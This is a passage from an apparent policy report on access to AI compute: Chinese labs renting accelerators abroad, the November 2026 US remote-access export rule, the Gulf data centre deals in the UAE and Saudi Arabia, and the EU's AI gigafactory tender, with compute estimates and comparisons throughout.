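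A Malaysian, Japanese or American company buys the accelerators and installs them in a place such as Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A Chinese lab rents part of the capacity, sends over its code and training data, and operates the training run remotely. When the run ends, the lab downloads the weights and runs the model at home on the chips it has there. People in the data centre business told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* in 2026 that many Chinese companies had settled on this compromise, "train abroad, run at home", because inference can run on weaker chips. Labs can also move the data on hard drives instead of over a network. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who carried drives of training data into Malaysian data centres.

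Some of the deals are public. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion contract gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 5,750 H100-equivalents for INF Tech and 37,500 for Tencent. The frontier training run calculated earlier needed 145,000, about 25 times INF Tech's total and four times Tencent's.

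### How much compute the renting supplied

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese companies get accelerators, in H100-equivalents:

| Route | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
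| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, renting was the largest source, supplying over a third of the total. Adding rented compute would roughly double the 5% of world compute that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners.

The rental estimate is also the weakest of the four. ChinaTalk gave each known or reported cluster a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for clusters nobody has found, and drew random values many times. The biggest unknown is a Johor cluster that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is what Chinese companies could conceivably get after American labs have taken their share, not an estimate of what they use, which cloud companies do not publish.

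Chinese labs can probably use the rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. That delay matters a lot if a lab splits one run between distant sites, but much less if the whole run takes place inside one data centre and only instructions and results travel. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

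### The law before November 2026

A rented chip stays where it is, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated renting one much like using software remotely. In its advisory opinions, BIS placed cloud computing capacity outside export law, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in force from 17 November 2023, required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company itself was located. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian firm.

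In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, and sorted countries into tiers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that countries in the second tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could each import chips equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if they aligned with American chip controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

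After the announcement, exporters asked whether the 2023 headquarters licence requirement had lapsed along with the newer ones, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new section of the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that it had not. The guidance added that "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, but it never defined the term, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The government had also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites abroad in January, when it eased sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the Federal Register (2026).

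In the summer of 2026 a Chinese company broke the law if it acquired restricted chips without a licence, but usually not if it rented them. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell products. If Moonshot acquired the servers, it needed a licence, but it usually would not have needed one to rent somebody else's servers in Thailand. In August the bureau's enforcement staff began reviewing such rentals, which The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* described as "perfectly legal".

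Tan gives three reasons why the US government left the gap open for so long. American intelligence agencies can learn something about Chinese developers from the cloud companies that serve them. The threat to close the gap was useful in negotiations, and Washington could carry it out only once. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. The argument for closing the gap was that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow people to rent it, and this became harder to resist as Chinese models improved.

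### What the rule requires

The new regulation is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment on it. The text became public on 16 November 2026, and the rule applied from 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced accelerators if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre serves companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

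"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate it for a chip, take the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rating as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the threshold is

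12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The H100 performs about half as many operations in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, but on numbers twice as long, so the score hardly changes. For B200s the threshold is about 300 chips.

That is a small amount of hardware. It would draw less than a megawatt before cooling, while data centres in Johor alone have contracted for over 2,300 megawatts, according to *Caijing*. It could run the question-and-answer service from the previous section for about 200,000 employees. A lab would need 52 years to complete the earlier training run on it. Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

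The rule adds up the compute at linked data centres, defined as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, a Chinese company could get round the rule by renting 700 H100s at each of 200 sites. It could perhaps still use many separate small sites for inference, where each copy of a model works alone. Training one model across those sites would require the kind of connection that makes them count as one.

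The control also applies after a chip is sold. Suppose a Singaporean operator buys 2,000 accelerators to serve a local bank, the bank leaves two years later, and ByteDance wants to rent the capacity. The operator owns the chips outright but needs an American licence for that change of use, even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign product does not remove the requirement. American export law normally has a *de minimis* exemption for foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but the exemption does not apply here.

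Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Washington may have no practical means of switching off machines in Johor, but its control over new supply also gives it influence over installed chips, because an operator that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to comply. Morrison Foerster also considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so some operators may have to worry about deals they had thought lawful.

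The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including BIS's only dedicated control category for model weights. It keeps the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and BIS's controls on accelerators reach further than before.

### A Malaysian data centre next to an American one

The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. Anyone sending advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now needs a licence unless the buyers and users have American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. In that case, the supplier only has to file a report.

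If a Malaysian state company and an American hyperscaler built identical data centres in Johor and each ordered the same 5,000 accelerators, the hyperscaler could take delivery without a licence. The state company's supplier would have to apply for one and wait, and might be refused or given a licence with conditions, even if the machines would serve only Malaysian hospitals. Both owners would need a licence to rent more than 758 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese companies, because that requirement applies worldwide.

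In the three-level scheme of Hawkins and colleagues, the Malaysian centre ranks higher because a domestic company operates it in Malaysia. But domestic ownership now makes it harder to obtain new chips. A Malaysian minister who wanted compute quickly would do best to rent it from the neighbouring American centre, and would then depend on a company that has to obey American orders, as Anthropic did in June. The state-owned centre is safer in that Washington cannot order its operator to drop the hospitals in the same way, but it may have trouble replacing its chips when they age.

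Designing a national chip would not avoid the problem either. According to Garcia Herrero, fabs such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence for chips designed in the four Southeast Asian countries, as well as for Chinese designs.

British-owned companies do not qualify for the exception. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, describes a plan by the British company Nscale to give Tencent access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. Even if each GB300 is rated only as a B200, that is 15,000 H100-equivalents, about 20 times the threshold. If the chips have not yet arrived, both parts of the rule apply, because the buyer is not American and the customer is Chinese.

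Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick singled out the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Evidence supports this for at least two of them, Malaysia and Thailand. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with over $3 billion of smuggling. According to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, American authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok firm with ties to Thailand's national AI programme in May 2026 for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers.

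The evidence for exempting American owners is weaker. ChinaTalk mentions an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The uncertain Johor cluster that dominates its rental estimate also involves Oracle. BIS can prosecute an American company more easily than a Malaysian one, which is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. The exemption also favours American cloud companies over their local competitors.

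Much of Southeast Asia's data centre growth depended on Chinese tenants. Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that some operators are now offering their capacity to American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule's first effect may therefore be cheaper compute for governments in the region that are content to rent.

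Malaysia has chosen to cooperate, advising its data centre operators not to host or serve seven companies on US blacklists, among them Megaspeed of Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Some analysts expect restrictions like these to push countries towards Chinese hardware. Tan doubts this can happen soon, since Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to spare for export.

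### The expected effect on Chinese labs

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai. They said Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source thought the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

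For a state that relies on Chinese weights as a fallback, a longer interval between releases matters even if each new model is as good as before. Suppose a release trails the best closed models by four to seven months at launch, in line with the British institute's estimate for cyber tasks. Just before the next release, the state is 10 to 13 months behind if releases are six months apart, and 16 to 19 months behind if they are a year apart, unless another lab fills the gap. If a US rule about chips in Johor lengthens that interval, it can weaken the fallback even of a government that has never rented chips there.

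This is some evidence that hardware is the bottleneck, because Moonshot and Z.ai have their own weights, staff and methods and lack only the chips. But it is weaker than it first appears, because most of the damage from the rule is still a forecast, and Moonshot's figure is for a complete loss of access, which is worse than what the rule imposes. Z.ai's delay began before the rule and came at least partly from American labs getting better at stopping distillation. More accelerators would only partly make up for losing access to those labs' models.

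Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, better design can partly make up for a lab's shortage of chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is gloomier about the combined pressure. Over a year or two, slower releases seem more likely than a collapse, partly because Chinese companies can still use domestic chips such as Huawei's, although these are weaker and in short supply.

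### Doubts about enforcement

A suppler needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how thoroughly suppliers must investigate. BIS expects data centres and exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This is difficult because many Chinese technology firms own their foreign businesses through layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and reorganise them often, according to the same Fulcrum commentary, republished by Eco-Business. Local operators and regulators frequently have no up-to-date ownership records.

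Tan, who wrote six months before the rule, foresaw further problems. Customers can use shell companies to hide their identity, disguise their location, or spread their work over several providers so that none sees the total. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run. The US Government Accountability Office has found that checks on physical shipments already stretch BIS, so most of the enforcement work would fall on the cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

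These weaknesses matter more for small rentals than for large ones. A tenant renting 700 accelerators through a Cayman company may well go unnoticed. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators in one place for months, and a site of that size has a known builder, a large power contract and usually lenders who will ask about the tenant. The rule will therefore probably work best against large rentals for frontier training, which worried Washington most.

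The rule may also leave a gap inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, and Tan notes that selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export. A Chinese lab might therefore still be able to rent accelerators in Texas, although Garcia Herrero reads the rule as covering data centres anywhere. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals too. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but in August it was still before the Senate. Chinese companies seem to have preferred sites outside the United States until now. Tan thinks this is most likely because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. A lab with nowhere else to train might accept that risk.

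## Gulf states hosting American-run data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, land and plenty of energy, but neither makes accelerators. Both governments want large AI data centres at home, and to get the chips they have accepted American companies as partners, customers and, in some cases, operators.

The UAE has a stake in chipmaking. Its state investor Mubadala backs GlobalFoundries, which is to run two chip plants under a $21 billion US-Japan deal, according to *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026). But the investment does not give Abu Dhabi a source of accelerators. GlobalFoundries is an American company that gave up on the most advanced processes in 2018, and the US government is taking a further 4% of its shares.

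### Stargate UAE and HUMAIN

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Five gigawatts is equal to more than a fifth of the data centre capacity that was under construction worldwide in September 2025.

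G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's subsidiary Khazna puts up the buildings, Nvidia supplies the chips, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. American cloud companies also plan to serve customers elsewhere in the region from the campus.

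Very little of the planned UAE-US AI campus was ready by late 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned capacity, and was starting to test the power, cooling and machines before customers could use them.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is HUMAIN, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. The oil company Aramco holds 49% of it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). HUMAIN aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. Saudi data centres of every kind had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026).

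HUMAIN's firm orders are much smaller than its targets. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia hardware, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports the company's estimate of about 27,000 GPUs, with the first deliveries due at the end of 2026 and the rest in 2027. The same month, HUMAIN was still seeking a contractor to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

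These figures allow a rough conversion from power to chips. HUMAIN's order works out at

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 GPUs ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per GPU,

including a share of the servers and other equipment. At that rate the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 GPUs. If each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, that is 160,000, slightly more than the large training run calculated earlier needed. The 34 megawatts that HUMAIN keeps for other customers would hold about 11,000 GPUs, or 27,000 H100-equivalents. That is too little for such a run but over twice what 100,000 public employees would need for the agents in the earlier example.

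HUMAIN's latest loans suggest that its owners consider the power supply at least as important as the chips. In November 2026, a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies breaks this down into $293 million for GPUs, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. The grid connections will outlast today's chips and can power whichever chips Saudi Arabia manages to buy later, but they add no computing capacity until those chips arrive.

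### The American licences

Washington approved chip exports to the two countries in stages. Under a framework agreed with Washington in May 2025, the UAE would get advanced American chips in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in American data centres. Officials had reportedly discussed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the country. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as part of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

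In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave the two national companies, G42 and HUMAIN, their first large approvals. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. At 3.1 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 109 megawatts. G42's allowance would fill just over half of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, and HUMAIN's would cover its 84-megawatt order with some left over.

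On 10 July 2026 the department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group of countries that gets the most favourable treatment under American export rules. Some newspapers described the change as an end to licensing. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's analysis, corrects them: the rule widens access to exceptions, and only for certain buyers. The rule itself, published in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), treats them as follows:

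| Buyer in the UAE | Does the supplier need a licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
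| All other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless the department adds them to the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, so a ministry can receive chips under it but a contractor working for the ministry cannot. The rule sets no limit on quantity, but other controls still apply, including those on particular users and uses, so an approved company cannot pass chips to a blacklisted one. An American export control officer stationed in the UAE works with the local authorities to watch for diversion.

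G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The American firms on the list face no such deadline. G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, and Hancock quotes an industry adviser who sees this as a way to keep access to chips. If G42 stayed Emirati and its new application failed, Oracle could still bring in accelerators for the next 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE without a licence, but G42 could not. A state may therefore have to choose between domestic ownership of its operating company and access to new chips.

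Matching investment is a further cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) states that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. If it matched the first phase dollar for dollar, it would put another $30 billion into data centres in the United States, under American law. The investments would presumably earn a return, but Washington could freeze them in a serious dispute.

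Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status in September 2026, so HUMAIN's suppliers still needed licences. HUMAIN is seeking outside investors and plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. The same adviser thinks these plans prepare it for an arrangement like G42's, although a simpler explanation is that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to draw less state money.

Gulf operators also have to follow the November 2026 rule on remote access, which limits how much compute they can rent to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a downgrade of the country's export status. The UAE could lose what it gained in July by failing to police one data centre. The Commerce Department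 issued the July rule without prior public comment, effective the same day, and could reverse it in the same way.

### Pax Silica and the AI export programme

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, connecting chip supply to wider political alignment. Its member countries would jointly secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to manufacturing and models. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg, its architect, spoke of "ensuring aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow" (quoted in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026). Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026.

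Members sign a declaration of shared aims, which does not entitle them to any chips. Singapore signed at the outset, yet the November 2026 rule singled it out along with four other countries. Membership may help a government when officials decide on its licences, but it is weak protection if those officials come to distrust the country's companies.

The American AI export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to offer other countries complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects packages for government help such as loans and guarantees, and the sellers must still comply with export controls. A package is convenient for a country with little expertise of its own and may come with cheap finance, but it makes the chips, the cloud service and the model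 all depend on one government. The fallback described earlier, switching to an open-weight model on hardware the state controls, is harder if an American company operates the hardware and the ministries have built their services around its software.

Chatham House says the UAE has aligned "from a position of strength". The country used its capital, energy and location to gain privileged access, and in return gave up the aim of full technological independence. The think tank warns that junior partners have few options if the larger power's priorities change, and recommends written agreements that specify when either side may suspend access.

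So far the priorities have favoured the UAE, partly because of the war with Iran, which American and Israeli forces began striking in February 2026. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's support for that operation when it upgraded the country's export status in July. By then, the Gulf's data centres had also come under attack in the war.

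### Attacks on data centres during the 2026 war

Iran responded to the strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. When Reuters reported on the damage on 11 September, about six months later, Amazon's status page still listed disruption to its cloud services there. By comparison, the American order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Amazon's disruption was not necessarily a complete outage, and customers could move work to other regions if their contracts and data laws allowed it.

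In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site's location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project told Reuters that it was indeed near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

Emirati officials have since been revising the plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with extra protection, and the rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably be built at several sites across the country. The officials are considering interceptors and jamming equipment against drones, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground halls. Data centres for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be built inside mountains in the north. G42 told Reuters that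 work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule.

Spreading accelerators across several sites reduces the damage from one strike and suits inference, but a large training run still needs its accelerators close together. With GPUs that each equal 2.5 H100s and need 3.1 kilowatts, the earlier run of 145,000 H100s would take about 58,000 GPUs and 180 megawatts in one place. A 200-megawatt site could power that run, but not the much larger ones developers are likely to want by the time the campus is finished.

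The attacks expose a gap in the usual case for owning hardware, which is that installed chips keep working when a supplier stops deliveries. A missile can destroy the chips, or make them useless by hitting the cooling plant or the substation. A Gulf state that needs replacements has to go back to American suppliers and perhaps to the Commerce Department. The UAE's air defences also depend on American supply, because they use Patriot and THAAD interceptors.

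Close ties with the United States probably increased the danger. The damaged buildings belonged to an American company, and Iran threatened a project with American partners next to a base with American troops. But three damaged sites are too few to show that Iran would have spared an Emirati-owned data centre. Iran would also have had a reason to attack a purely national one if it had served the Emirati armed forces. Domestic ownership does not remove the need for air defence, and a host state has to provide it even for capacity that mostly serves foreign customers.

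### What a host could do with the machines in a crisis

The host state's strongest advantage is physical possession of the hardware. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving the UAE, Emirati police could enter the data centres within an hour, an option that a customer of a data centre in Virginia does not have.

If the government took over the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE after commissioning, it would have about 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run agents for roughly 1.4 million employees on the earlier assumptions. OpenAI could probably erase or lock its weights remotely before anyone reached them, so the government would have to install an open-weight model and rebuild its services around it. Engineers who had never run the cluster would need to take over its network, storage and job scheduling, possibly without passwords or manuals.

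The machines would then wear out and fall behind. If 5% failed each year and no spares arrived, about 137,000 H100-equivalents would remain after three years. That loss is small compared with the rate at which the rest of the world adds capacity, as the earlier cut-off calculation showed. The effect of losing software support is harder to estimate. Yew and colleagues note that companies need a paid licence to use Nvidia's model-building tools commercially, at a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year. For HUMAIN's 27,000 GPUs, that would cost about $120 million a year. A government that had seized the hardware would be unlikely to worry about unpaid licences, but it would lose security fixes and support for new models.

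Seizing an American-run data centre would give the host state an emergency supply of inference for perhaps a few years. It would be a poor way to stay near the frontier, since the host could expect no more chips, and it might also lose its investments in the United States. The threat of seizure may be more useful to the host than seizure itself, because an American company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi has a reason to argue in Washington against cutting the UAE off. That influence will remain limited while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and customers can move elsewhere.

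### The comparison with oil

Foreign companies have controlled a strategic industry in the Gulf states before. Yew and colleagues compare sales of "sovereign AI" with the oil concessions of the 20th century, which gave American and European companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They quote a historian as saying that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership for national modernisation, much as Nvidia now describes its agreements with governments.

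Yew and colleagues describe how oil-producing states remained dependent on foreign expertise after nationalising their wells, because their workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery while research and engineering stayed abroad. New contracts in the 1970s gave governments more formal control, but many lacked the staff to check what the companies were doing. Data centres could create a similar dependence. Nvidia is training Saudi government and university scientists to develop and deploy models, and Yew and colleagues suggest asking whether such programmes teach skills that work with any supplier's technology or only with Nvidia's. A Gulf state that wanted a fallback could ask for its own engineers to join the operating team and test whether they could run a cluster without the American staff.

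Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract a resource the host already had, whereas AI companies offer to bring one. For a government considering seizure, a more important difference is that a data centre loses its value faster than an oilfield. An oilfield can produce for decades with maintenance, and a barrel from an old well sells for the same price as one from a new well. A seized data centre does at most the same amount of computing each year, and less as equipment breaks down, while newer chips elsewhere compute more cheaply and the most capable models need more computing.

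The difference also changes who gains bargaining power over time. An oil or mining company loses bargaining power with a government once it has spent money on wells or shafts it cannot take away, which political economists call the "obsolescing bargain". A data centre's buildings and grid connections give the host government the same advantage. But the accelerators need replacing every few years, and each replacement gives the supplier and its government another chance to set conditions.

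Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept much of the foreign staff, so production continued while Saudis learned to run the company. In AI, by contrast, a Gulf company is currently under pressure to become American. G42 has until April 2027 to do so or ask the US government for permission to keep buying chips as an Emirati company.

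## The EU's gigafactories and the proposal to host American data centres

Like the Gulf states, the European Union has no company that makes leading AI accelerators, so it has to decide how much of everything else to own. Two plans were under discussion in 2026. The European Commission wants consortia under European leadership to build up to seven very large data centres, called AI gigafactories, with public bodies committed to buying part of their computing time. The Europe 2031 scenario calls for a build-out many times larger and would let American companies own much of it, with the aim of securing access to the best models. That plan depends on whether Europe would have any control over a data centre on its soil whose owner has to obey American law.

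### What the EU has promised to buy

The legal basis for the gigafactories is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026), which governments adopted in January 2026. It put them under the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The call for tenders followed on 30 July. Up to €10 billion of EU and national money should attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026).

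Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, gives the size of each site as at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. The minimums in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) are lower for most sites, and they count H100-equivalents, not chips:

| | Each of 4 medium sites | Each of 3 large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
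| H100-equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |
| Power capacity, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

A large site could therefore qualify with about 40,000 of Nvidia's B200s, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The firm public money is therefore about €2 billion, a fifth of the advertised €10 billion. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. The EU also limits its share to 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. To draw the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend

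€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

on equipment alone, while EuroHPC JU expects a whole gigafactory to cost at least €4 to 5 billion. A site built near the lower end of that estimate could not collect the maximum even if the money were there.

The regulation let the EU either pay for part of the hardware, with the Joint Undertaking owning that part for at least five years, or commit to buying computing time. The call uses the second option. A consortium raises the capital itself, has up to 18 months to open the site, and then receives public payments for five years. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but the EU will own none of the accelerators.

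The promised public money would pay for a fairly small part of each site. In the first phase, a large site would receive €400 million from the EU and national governments over five years, or roughly $90 million a year. In late November, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in Asia, or $63,000 a year. At that price, the money would pay for about 1,400 B300s, or 3,600 H100-equivalents if each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, which is 9% of the site's minimum. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, so the public share might be closer to a fifth. However, the EU also wants managed services, which cost more than bare machines.

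At the same prices, the committed funding for all seven sites would buy about 18,000 H100-equivalents. That could run the question-and-answer service from the earlier example for 5 million public employees, or agents for about 155,000, which makes it a useful fallback for essential services. Public authorities can ask for a large undivided block of machines for training, but a consortium only has to provide one on a "best-efforts basis". The large training run calculated earlier would occupy an entire 40,000-unit site for a year, or a 100,000-unit site for 145 days.

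Bidding for the gigafactories has been slow. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. Companies often file complicated tenders in the last few days, so the lack of early bids is little evidence of weak interest. A more informative delay came on 5 November, when the Joint Undertaking moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their budgets and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). A bid is eligible only if the host country has made a written financial commitment.

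Some countries have been quicker. Portugal has set aside up to €200 million for computing time at a proposed site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Before the latest extension, Agence Europe expected the awards in early 2027. If contracts followed soon after and a consortium used its full 18 months, its first machines would start running in the second half of 2028.

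### Who may own and run a gigafactory

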